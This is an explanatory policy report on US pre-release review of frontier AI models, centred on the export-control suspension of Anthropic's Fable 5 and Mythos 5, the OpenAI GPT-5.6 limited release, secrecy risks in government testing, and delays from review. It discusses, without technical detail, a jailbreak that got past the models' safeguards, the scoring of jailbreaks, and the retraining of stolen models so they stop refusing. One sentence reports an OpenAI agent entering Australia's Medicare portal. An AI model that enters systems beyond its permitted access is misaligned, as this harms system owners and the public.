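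Export controls require a licence to send sensitive goods or technology abroad. BIS normally sets them by publishing rules, but it can also send an "is informed" letter privately telling one company that it now needs a licence for something that previously needed none. The requirement takes effect immediately. The Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent such letters to semiconductor firms about particular customers in China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes. Kessler told Congress that these letters don't need the formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that a licence application does, and that Anthropic's letter had no interagency review.

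Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers accept that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for that concern. But concern about Chinese and Russian intelligence doesn't obviously justify requiring licences for Canadians, and the lawyers found no precedent for using the power so broadly.

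It is also doubtful that Anthropic exported anything. When a customer in Toronto uses Fable 5, they send a question to Anthropic's servers and get an answer back, but the model stays on the servers. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

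To cover foreigners inside the United States, the government needed a further rule, which treats "releasing" technology to a foreign national as exporting it to that person's country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call an answer from Fable 5 a release of the model. The department might reply that foreign labs can train a copy on a model's answers, a process called distillation. The essay counters that the rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct its source code.

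A better argument for the government is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thinks this could cover answers containing the information needed to carry out cyberattacks. However, this would justify a ban on all answers only if Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein thinks the clearest legal basis was for controlling the model's weights, since they are the technology itself. But those controls would have affected only Anthropic's foreign staff, possibly including people it needed to fix the problem.

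In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer at Centre Law Group defends the speed of the suspension, arguing that if officials thought a bypass could give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and debate the technical merits later. This argument would be more persuasive if the pause had caused little disruption. A British MP said hospitals, companies and researchers in his country had been using Fable 5. Defenders who had been using Mythos 5 also lost access to it.

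No court settled these questions before the restrictions ended. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, and its case was still pending a week later when the department withdrew the requirement. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. The company also changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on users' citizenship, which might allow it to comply with a similar order without switching the model off for Americans.

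### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost daily. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. According to Anthropic, these organisations operate and defend American critical infrastructure. Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, even though it had fewer safeguards. Lutnick apparently relied more on controlling who used the model than on its safeguards. He also reserved the right to change the requirements again, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

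On 30 June he lifted the restrictions on both models. He said in his letter, seen by Reuters and quoted in Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on releases of these and future models. Anthropic had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though the company admitted that the classifier would interrupt harmless programming work more often.

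It isn't clear whether the repair or the promises changed Lutnick's mind. If Anthropic is right that the technique never gave users anything dangerous, the new classifier that blocks it prevents little harm. On Sacks's account, the classifier is the repair Amodei should have agreed to make on 12 June. But if the repair took even a few days, Anthropic could not have finished it in 90 minutes, so the immediate question that afternoon was whether to withdraw the model.

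Four members of the House, two from each party, had asked Lutnick on 18 June for facts that would settle much of this. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) lists twelve questions, including when officials first warned Anthropic, who had evaluated the model, whether the department had tested other models against the same standard, and what would persuade it to lift the order.

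When Kessler was asked in his July testimony whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. The only public account of CAISI's findings comes from Anthropic, which says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". CAISI might have thought so and still considered the model too dangerous for officials to rely on the safeguards. Without CAISI's own assessment, outsiders can't tell whether officials overruled their testers or were influenced by the Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic.

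### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the restrictions on Anthropic. OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Next Web (2026) reported that access was approved customer by customer. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step towards wider availability in the following weeks.

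The company complied but objected to the precedent, saying that it did not believe such a process should become the "long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

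The government's intervention with OpenAI was much milder than the one against Anthropic. OpenAI had not yet launched the model, so no customers lost a tool they were already using. OpenAI presented its choice as cooperation while officials worked out the new framework. But it made that choice two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a company that declined to withdraw a model, and outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced the decision.

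### Did early access fail for lack of rules?

If officials and Anthropic had agreed before launch which kinds of jailbreak would justify withdrawing Fable 5, they could have checked Amazon's report against that standard. CAISI could have tried the same prompts on other models, as Anthropic later did. Instead, the government restricted the model worldwide about a day after Amazon's call. Hoefer argues that the government could already test models but lacked a published standard for which findings should lead to which restrictions.

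Officials may also have disagreed among themselves. When Lutnick lifted the restrictions, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "ensure alignment across the US Government". If some officials had accepted the release and others cancelled it three days later, the failure was partly one of coordination, and more testing time would not have prevented it.

A standard would still have to settle some hard questions. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily people can find it. On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique scores low on the first two measures. It might score high on the last, because asking a model to fix software is an obvious thing to try.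 The overall judgment would then depend on how officials weighed the scores. Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools also builds in the argument Anthropic had just been making to the government, so officials might reasonably want their own version.

Rules would not have removed every cause of the clash, because the executive order leaves export-control powers intact. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that Lutnick's letter was the mandatory preclearance that the order had disclaimed, applied with even less process. A published standard would have made it easier to see whether he was departing from policy, but it might not have stopped him.

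### Did early access make officials readier to intervene?

The Fable 5 case is weak evidence that pre-release testing led to the suspension. The warning came in a call from Amazon, and Lutnick's legal powers did not depend on any earlier testing. A government that had never seen the model could have received the same call and sent the same letter. If the tests went as Anthropic describes, they gave officials a reason to leave the model alone.

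GPT-5.6 fits the theory better, because officials previewed the model and then asked OpenAI to limit its release. But they had just restricted a model with strong hacking abilities, and might have made the same request based on OpenAI's description alone. An administration official had already told Axios in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the government.

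The evidence is clearer that the intervention led to more early access. On the day the restrictions ended, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power to support their testing. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary route in the executive order. A lab that gives officials access to its next model after that warning may be doing so partly to avoid a letter like the one Anthropic received.

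Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, feared the opposite, that labs would become less open with the government. Both effects could happen if labs hand over the models officials ask for but volunteer less about the weaknesses they find themselves. But secrecy would not have protected Anthropic in this case, because Fable 5 was already public and Amazon could test it without Anthropic's help.

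## Can rivals and spies learn a lab's secrets through the government?

After the Fable 5 dispute, labs have more reason to give officials whatever they ask for, so what happens to that information matters more. A rival company or a foreign intelligence service could learn a lab's secrets from an agency that has tested its models. The harm would depend mostly on what the lab had handed over. Leaked weights would give the recipient the product itself, while a leaked release date would be useless after the launch.

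### What is worth stealing

The table ranks six kinds of information, with 1 as the highest. The ranks are rough judgements.

| Information | Value to a rival | Usefulness to a safety reviewer | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 | 6 | A thief can run the finished model without paying to train it. A reviewer needs to use the model but rarely needs to own a copy. |
| Training methods | 2 | 3 | A rival can apply them to every later model. A reviewer mainly needs the part about safeguards and monitoring. |
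| Data sources | 3 | 5 | A good way of choosing and filtering data can take years to develop. A reviewer mostly wants to know whether the data included dangerous material or the test's own questions. |
| Training scale | 4 | 4 | Rivals can partly estimate it from chip purchases and power use. For a reviewer, it is an early sign that a model may be powerful. |
| Capability scores | 5 | 1 | Anyone can measure them after release. Before release, they are the main evidence of danger. |
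| Release dates | 6 | 2 | They lose their value at launch. A reviewer can't schedule tests or warnings without them. |

The information rivals want most is generally what safety reviewers need least, so a lab can withhold much of it without making a safety review much worse. For example, a reviewer can ask whether the training data included detailed work on pathogens instead of asking for a list of sources. Methods are harder to separate this way, because a reviewer needs to know how a lab's filters work, and the same description would help a criminal get around them.

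The gap is widest for weights. Testers can question a version of a model with reduced safeguards, and even retrain it, while it stays on the developer's servers. But they have to trust the developer to run the right model, and the developer may be able to read their questions. That is a serious problem for the NSA's classified test. NIST (2026) announced in May that CAISI's new agreements support testing in classified environments, which could mean installing a copy of a model on a government network. A lab that sells to the Pentagon may already have done this.

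Rivals and spies also want different things. An American competitor with a strong model of its own couldn't openly sell a stolen one, so it would probably prefer to learn how the model was trained. A foreign intelligence service could run stolen weights in secret and train the model to stop refusing requests.

Not everything a lab calls a trade secret is one in law. Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, explain that European law protects information only if it isn't generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who takes reasonable steps to protect it. They doubt that huge collections of public web pages qualify. The "recipe" for selecting the data is a better candidate, as are specialised datasets compiled by hand. They also think a rival could rarely work out the recipe from a list of datasets, because many ways of filtering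 and ranking could produce a similar list.

Their argument concerns the public summary of training data that the EU requires, which is much less detailed than what a regulator might request. A list of sources could also save a rival some work, even if no court would call it a trade secret. But officials can still apply the distinction between data and recipe by asking what went into a model without asking how the lab chose it.

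### Public-records requests

The simplest way to get a document from a federal agency is to request it under the Freedom of Information Act, which anyone can do, including a competitor. Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information that they obtained from someone outside the government.

For decades, many courts made companies prove that disclosure would probably cause them "substantial competitive harm". The Supreme Court ended that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop in the country took in food stamps each year from 2005 to 2010. At trial, witnesses said that rival grocers could use the figures to choose sites for new shops. The judge accepted that disclosure might do some competitive harm but was not convinced that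 the harm would be substantial, and ordered the department to release the data.

The department told the retailers that it wouldn't appeal, and their trade association took the case to the Supreme Court. The Court decided that "confidential" in the act means private or secret. Six justices joined the opinion, as the Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) notes. The other three would have required companies to show some harm.

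An official deciding whether to release a lab's document would now ask roughly these questions:

1. Is the information commercial, and did it come from the lab?
2. Does the lab customarily keep it private, and has it actually done so?
3. Did the government assure the lab that it would keep the information private?

If all three answers are yes, the exemption applies, and the lab doesn't have to prove that disclosure would hurt it. If only the third answer is no, the outcome is uncertain, because the Supreme Court has not decided whether a promise of confidentiality is necessary. A lab can remove that doubt by getting the promise in writing before it sends any information. Executive Order 14409 leaves the wording of such promises to the agencies and labs, and the terms can change. The labs that signed testing agreements in 2024 now have updated ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier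 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

A lab's training plan would easily pass this test. A release date that the lab had already given to reporters would fail the second question. Scores that CAISI measures itself are a harder case, because the agency produced them rather than obtaining them from the lab. An agency could argue that the scores reveal confidential information about the model, or rely on a separate exemption if they are classified.

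So far, the government has been reluctant to release even its own policy documents, as the Protect Democracy Project found when it requested papers on the testing framework. A rival that wanted a lab's capability scores would probably get them sooner by waiting for the model's release. Public-records law is therefore a poor way to obtain a lab's secrets, and the exemption that protects those secrets also makes it harder for the public to learn what testers found.

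The case also shows a limit of the exemption, which allows the agency to withhold information but doesn't require it to. Argus Leader therefore argued that a ruling for the retailers would only let the department choose whether to release the data. The Supreme Court found that such a ruling would still help the retailers, because the department had promised not to release the data unless a court ordered it to. A lab would need some other protection if its agency didn't make a similar commitment.

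### Leaks by officials

The Trade Secrets Act, a criminal law, provides part of that protection. Under section 1905 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, federal employees who disclose a company's trade secrets or processes without legal authority lose their jobs and face a fine, up to a year in prison, or both. That maximum sentence is light compared with the ten years allowed under section 1902 for an official who leaks a crop report early, when it could move market prices.

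The act also has gaps. It covers anyone "being an officer or employee" of the United States, so it may not apply to an official who reveals secrets after leaving. It covers private-sector staff who are or were on assignment to an agency under one exchange programme, but it doesn't mention contractors in general. An agency that hires a security firm to test models would have to bind the firm to secrecy by contract.

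Prosecutions under the act are rare. TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* had listed two by August 2026 for the fiscal year that began in October 2025. Either few officials leak companies' secrets, or the government seldom catches and charges those who do.

Many people may see a model that a lab shows to CAISI. According to NIST, evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through a task force of specialists from several agencies. A wider group can find more dangers, since a nuclear weapons expert will notice things that a programmer misses, but it also makes a leak harder to trace.

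The Fable 5 dispute showed that confidential dealings between labs and officials can quickly reach the press. Some of the leaks may have come from Anthropic. They mostly revealed who had said what to whom, which is much less useful to a competitor than a training method. But officials who describe a company's negotiations to reporters might also mention a release date or a disappointing test score.

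Labs would most like to know how often a government tester has leaked a technical secret, but a lack of publicly known leaks wouldn't prove there were none. A lab may never notice that someone copied its method, because nothing goes missing, and a rival that benefits has no reason to say so. If a rival later releases a model with a similar feature, it could have got the idea from one of the lab's former employees or from its own research.

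The number of evaluations is also small. Even if none of CAISI's first 40 had led to a leak, that record would be compatible with a risk of up to about 7 per cent per evaluation. If each evaluation carries the same independent chance *p* of a leak, the chance of seeing no leaks in 40 is (1 − *p*)^40, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 7 per cent. This limit assumes that someone detects every leak. If people detected only half of them, it would be about 14 per cent.

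### People who move between agencies and labs

Government testers need staff who understand frontier models, and most people who do have worked at a lab. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor in 2024, had earlier led a team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he joined UK AISI. Testers may also leave for labs, which can pay them far more. The executive order will increase this movement between labs and government, since it tells the Office of Personnel Management to hire more cybersecurity specialists through the US Tech Force, which recruits technologists for short government stints.

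Suppose a tester spends a year at CAISI and then joins one of the five labs whose models she examined. She can't memorize the models' weights, and if she only queried the models, she learned little about how the labs trained them. A rival that wants a training method would do better to hire the engineer who designed it. California, where most of these labs have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

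But the tester has seen several labs' unreleased models under the same conditions. Unlike an engineer at a single lab, she knows which were weakest and which attacks worked on each. That knowledge would help her new employer decide what to improve before its next launch. It would go out of date within months, so a short ban on working for a lab she had recently tested would prevent much of the harm. A long ban would make recruitment harder for agencies that already struggle to pay competitive salaries.

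Testers can also carry secrets between labs without changing jobs. For example, they might learn how one lab's filter catches a dangerous request that a user has split into harmless-looking pieces. If they then test a second lab's filter against similar requests and advise that lab on a fix, they may pass on part of the first lab's design. NIST lists voluntary product improvements among the purposes of its agreements, so such advice is part of the testers' job. Testers can reduce the risk by describing only the weakness and letting the second lab find its own fix.

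### Partners that are also competitors

The largest software companies are among the organisations that most need early access to a model that finds software flaws, and some of them also train frontier models. Google and Microsoft both joined Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Such partners can measure a model's abilities weeks or months before the public can. They could also try to train a copy on its answers, although labs usually forbid this in their terms of use and can watch for the large number of queries it takes.

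Anthropic invited these companies itself, so it evidently thought the benefit to defenders outweighed the risk. When officials help choose the partners, as the executive order allows, a lab could come under pressure to accept a company it would have left out. For example, officials might want a rival cloud company to have the model because hospitals rely on its servers. That could be an excellent reason, but the lab would still bear the commercial cost.

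Partners can also pass information to the government, as Amazon did with its report on Fable 5. A company that tests a competitor's model may be well qualified to judge it but also have a stake in the result.

Partners usually receive less than testers do. A company that wants to repair its own software needs to query the model, with safeguards suited to defensive work. It doesn't need the model's training history or CAISI's report on the model. Officials can therefore give partners early access without sharing most of what they know about the lab.

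### Break-ins to government systems

The Congressional Research Service warned in July 2026 that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target for malicious actors. It didn't estimate how likely an attack is, but the government has lost valuable collections of data before.

In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records, disclosed that intruders had stolen background-investigation files on 21.5 million people. The files included forms on which applicants for security clearances had listed their relatives, foreign contacts, debts and drug use. The intruders also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. They had been in the network for about a year before anyone discovered them. American officials blamed hackers linked to China.

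Each of these files was mainly of interest to the agency that might hire the person it described, but together they gave a foreign intelligence service a guide to much of the American government. Test results on frontier models could also become more valuable when stored together, because an intruder who obtained reports on five labs could compare weaknesses across most of the American industry.

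The NSA, which runs the classified test, has lost secrets before. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that security researchers traced to the agency. Attackers built one of them into WannaCry, a program that locked computers in many countries in May 2017 and disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

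WannaCry is the closer precedent for the new American scheme's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Section 2 of the executive order, as published in the Federal Register, creates the clearinghouse under the Treasury Department to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them, prioritize repairs and distribute patches. To do that well, it needs to know about unrepaired flaws, and an intruder who stole its list could learn of them without using a frontier model.

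Government networks are still porous. An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal without hostile instructions, and a determined intelligence service would have a better chance of getting into government systems.

How much an intruder could take depends on how the agency tests. Suppose a lab has a 5 per cent chance of losing its weights in a given year, and it gives copies to three agencies that each have an independent 2 per cent chance of losing theirs. The chance that at least one copy gets out more than doubles, to about 10.6 per cent (1 − 0.95 × 0.98³). If the agencies instead use the model on the lab's servers, they don't hold copies that could be stolen. An intruder could still steal an official's login and question a version of the model without safeguards, but the lab could cut off that access as soon as it noticed.

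### How safe are secrets inside the labs?

A lab's own systems hold everything listed in the table, and thieves have already targeted AI companies directly. In March 2024 federal prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Ding was an insider with legitimate access, and an agency's security checks may also fail to stop that kind of thief. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and read employees' discussions of its technology.

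The lab will usually remain a better target than the government for anyone seeking weights or training methods, because an agency that tests through the lab's servers has neither. A company has a weak security case for withholding its release date from the government if hundreds of its employees already know it. The case is stronger when officials ask for copies of models or details of architecture and training data, because rivals would value these most and each new holder adds to the risk.

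Sharing a lab's secrets with government agencies can do harm even if the lab's own security is poor. A lab chooses its own security and bears the consequences of its own mistakes, but if a federal office loses the lab's data, the lab is harmed by a risk it didn't control.

However, contact with the government may also make a lab safer. Trump's June 2026 memorandum to the national security agencies directs the defence secretary, the energy secretary and the heads of the intelligence community and the NSA to help industry secure its data centres and AI technology. The Congressional Research Service says this could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support. An intelligence agency may know that foreign hackers are targeting a lab before the lab does. If its warnings cut the lab's own risk in the example above from 5 to 3 per cent, the total risk after giving one agency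 a copy would be about 4.9 per cent (1 − 0.97 × 0.98), slightly below the original 5 per cent. With three copies, the total would be 8.7 per cent.

### When the government discloses a secret on purpose

An agency may also decide to publish what a company gave it. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto, a chemical company, had spent more than $23.6 million producing health, safety and environmental data to get its pesticides registered. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to publish some of the data and to use them to assess competitors' products. Monsanto argued that this would take its property without the compensation the Constitution requires.

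The justices agreed that a trade secret can be property. Whether disclosing it would count as a taking depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted the data, and the answer changed with the law in force:

- Before October 1972, the pesticide law was silent about how the agency could use or disclose such data. Monsanto had no promise to rely on, so disclosure would not be a taking.
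- From October 1972 to September 1978, a company could mark its data as trade secrets, and the law guaranteed that they would stay confidential. Disclosing those data could be a taking.
- After September 1978, the law told companies in advance that the agency could disclose safety data. A company that submitted data on those terms had accepted them, so disclosure would not be a taking.

Monsanto had also cited the Trade Secrets Act, but the justices replied that it punishes only unauthorised disclosure and is "not a guarantee of confidentiality". The act also gives companies no assurance about how an agency uses their data internally. An agency may therefore be free to use one lab's test results when it assesses another lab's model, unless it has promised not to.

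An AI lab's legal protection therefore depends heavily on the wording of its testing agreement. A lab with a clear promise of secrecy is in a similar position to Monsanto in the middle period, while a lab that agrees to let officials share or publish findings is more like Monsanto after 1978. The executive order offers little protection because it creates no enforceable rights. Labs do have one argument that Monsanto lacked. Pesticide companies submitted data in exchange for a registration that let them sell their products, which the Supreme Court saw as a fair bargain. A lab in the voluntary scheme gets no licence, so the government would find it harder to argue that the lab had traded away its secrecy.

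Even a lab that wins may get less than it wants. If the government takes property for a public use, the remedy is compensation, and the justices held that the trial judge was wrong to stop the agency from applying the law. An arbitrator can estimate the price of pesticide data from what they cost to produce, but a training method that keeps a lab four months ahead of its rivals is much harder to price. The case would also be of little use to a lab whose data foreign hackers stole from an agency, because the government wouldn't have chosen to disclose anything.

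### Confidentiality under the EU's AI Act

The European Commission can demand much more from a lab than American testers can, so European secrecy rules have more to protect. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the authorities that enforce the act to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. Under *Recital 167* in the act's preamble, everyone involved in applying the act should respect the confidentiality of what they learn. But Margoni and King explain that Article 78 refers to the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which permits some disclosures in the public interest, such as those by whistleblowers.

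Lawyers disagree about whether Article 78 also lets companies keep information from the regulator. Gauci (2025) argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that in practice it does. Regulators may request only what is strictly necessary, and the act doesn't define that standard. A company can often delay them just by claiming that something is secret, and they might then have to go to court to see the documents.

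Margoni and King, by contrast, think the article restricts what information authorities may pass on but doesn't cancel the company's duty to provide it. Their reading fits better with the Commission's powers of inspection, and a promise of confidentiality would be unnecessary if companies could refuse to hand over their secrets.

Both sides draw support from *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A company that rated people's creditworthiness had refused to explain a rating because its method was secret. The judges held that a company can't settle such a dispute itself and must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. The case concerned data protection, but it could plausibly be extended to AI models.

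Gauci may still be right about delay. He wrote in July 2025, more than a year before the Commission could enforce these duties, so he was predicting how companies would behave. A large lab has good lawyers, and a three-month dispute could outlast the period before a release.

Publishing information carries different risks from disclosing it confidentially to a regulator. A lab has good reason to object to publishing its filter design, but if it also objects to a regulator reading the design in a secure room, it needs to show why the room isn't secure enough.

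### Confidentiality in California

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they must publish where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can later check whether the redactions were honest.

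The reports that California exempts from public-records requests contain little that a rival could use. A summary of the risks from internal use might reveal that a powerful unreleased model exists, but the law doesn't require the developer to explain how it trained the model.

The protection is weaker once California sends an incident report to the federal government. State officials need only weigh the risk to trade secrets before sending it, and California's exemption wouldn't cover the federal copy. If someone requested that copy under the federal act, the agency would have to rely on Exemption 4 or another federal exemption to withhold it. It could then matter whether the government had promised secrecy, and the developer would have made its report to California, not to the federal government.

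From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also publish a yearly summary of anonymised and combined incident details. The summary must not compromise a developer's trade secrets. But only a handful of companies train models this large, so in a year with one or two incidents, rivals might easily guess whose they were.

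## Does review before release slow labs down or favour the largest?

A government review can delay a lab's release even if none of the lab's secrets leak. The length of the delay depends on how long the lab would have tested the model anyway, and a careful lab might lose no time. The paperwork gives little reason to think reviews favour the largest labs, because the American state laws and Anthropic's federal proposal exempt small firms from most or all of it. There is more reason to think so where officials decide in private who knows the rules and who gets a new model first.

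### From 90 days to 30

In early May 2026, a day before CAISI announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, the *New York Times* reported that the administration was considering mandatory review, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early, unsigned draft of the executive order would have made review compulsory. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, replied that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

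By 21 May the draft executive order was voluntary and gave agencies up to 90 days with a model. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated their support (Kahn, *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, 2026). But David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg all phoned Trump to object, and he called off the signing that day. Sacks reportedly feared that voluntary vetting would work like a licence and slow releases, and that a later administration could easily make it mandatory. Trump said the order "could have been a blocker" and that he didn't want to endanger the American lead over China (Insurance Journal, *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked*, 2026).

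The order he signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group. Its managing director, Sean Cooksey, called the change a "minor win" for the industry because the rest of the order was much the same. A law firm's analysis on Mondaq describes 30 days as a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions. A White House spokeswoman said the order would "balance innovation and security", IAPP reported. None of these accounts includes an estimate of how long a good test takes, so the 30-day limit looks like the result of bargaining.

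### How much delay a review adds

Suppose a review takes *R* days, and the lab would have spent another *L* days on its own tests before launching. If both can test at the same time, the launch slips by:

*net delay = R − L, or zero if L is larger than R*

| Testing the lab had planned anyway | 14-day review | 30-day review | 90-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 days | 30 days | 90 days |
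| 20 days | 0 | 10 days | 70 days |
| 45 days | 0 | 0 | 45 days |
| 90 days | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the maximum review from 90 days to 30 could therefore save up to 60 days for a lab that would have tested for a month or less, but nothing for one that would have tested for three months. The actual review could be shorter than either maximum. But a lab that would otherwise have launched straight to the public also has to wait while trusted partners use the model.

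Two reported details of the unpublished framework make it harder for the government's and the lab's tests to overlap. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. This makes the government's results more relevant to the final product, but a lab has finished most of its own tests by then, so *L* is small. Axios also reported that employees would have limited access to the models during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took these employees to include the company's own staff. If they include the lab's safety testers, those testers may have to wait until officials finish, and the full 30 days would count as delay.

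Labs don't routinely publish how long they test a finished model, so critics who count the whole review as delay and supporters who say it adds none are both guessing about *L*.

GPT-5.6 is the best real example. It was the first model that the government asked an American company to restrict before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a limited preview was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible, The Information reported. The preview began on 26 June, and the public launch followed 13 days later, on 9 July. The net delay is less certain. It was 13 days if OpenAI was ready to sell the model to everyone on 26 June, and longer if the talks had already held up the preview.

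Some of that time apparently went into improving the product. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)). He had good reason to be polite about officials who would review his next model. But if the changes fixed real problems, OpenAI might have needed some of that time anyway.

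An unpredictable delay can cost a lab more than a fixed one of the same average length. A lab that knows a review will take 20 days can book computing power and advertising for day 21. If the review is equally likely to take no time or 40 days, the lab has to keep both ready for weeks or risk launching without them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accepts that frontier models need assessment before release, but complained in July that "without rules, businesses can't plan" (Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*).

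### Seven weeks at the top

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of model capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead on that index changed hands 17 times, and the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. A net delay of 30 days would equal about 60 per cent of that time, and a delay of 90 days would be almost twice as long.

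A delay from review matters to a lab's competitive position only if its rivals are not delayed too. Suppose lab A has the best model ready on 1 March, and lab B has a better one ready 49 days later, on 19 April.

| Who waits | A launches | B launches | A's time in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 March | 19 April | 49 days |
| Both, for 30 days | 31 March | 19 May | 49 days |
| Both, for 90 days | 30 May | 18 July | 49 days |
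| Only A, for 30 days | 31 March | 19 April | 19 days |
| Only A, for 90 days | 30 May | 19 April | None |

If both labs wait equally long, A leads B for as long as it would have without review. A's customers are worse off, though, because they get the model later.

Delaying every release by the same amount doesn't necessarily slow the pace of progress. If a lab finishes a new model every six months and each one waits 30 days, the public still gets a new model every six months. The delays add up only if a review holds up work on the next model. Limiting staff access to a model during review could do this, because engineers use their newest model to help build the next one.

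The seven-week figure measures capability, and a lab can keep most of its customers after falling to second place. It also counts each model separately, so a model's time at the top ends even when the same lab's newer model overtakes it. A lab may therefore lose less business from a delay than the comparison suggests.

It is more doubtful that labs will face equal delays. In the spring, the White House reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies, but Kahn pointed out that it didn't apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's trusted-access programme for GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. De Mooy (2026) argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the handling of GPT-5.6 left undefined when the review period starts, what would justify extending it, and what happens when it runs out. A lab can lose its lead if officials take a week longer to start its review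 than a rival's.

### Who escapes the delay

Foreign developers can release models without waiting for an American review. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four, according to Epoch AI. A 30-day review is therefore unlikely to give Chinese companies the lead, even if it postpones release by the full 30 days. A 90-day delay would have equalled three-quarters of the smallest gap.

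However, when Trump worries about losing the lead to China, he conflates what American labs can build with what they are selling. A review delays the sale, but the lab keeps the model and what it learned from training it. Chinese companies would gain some time to compete against older American products, and perhaps some customers.

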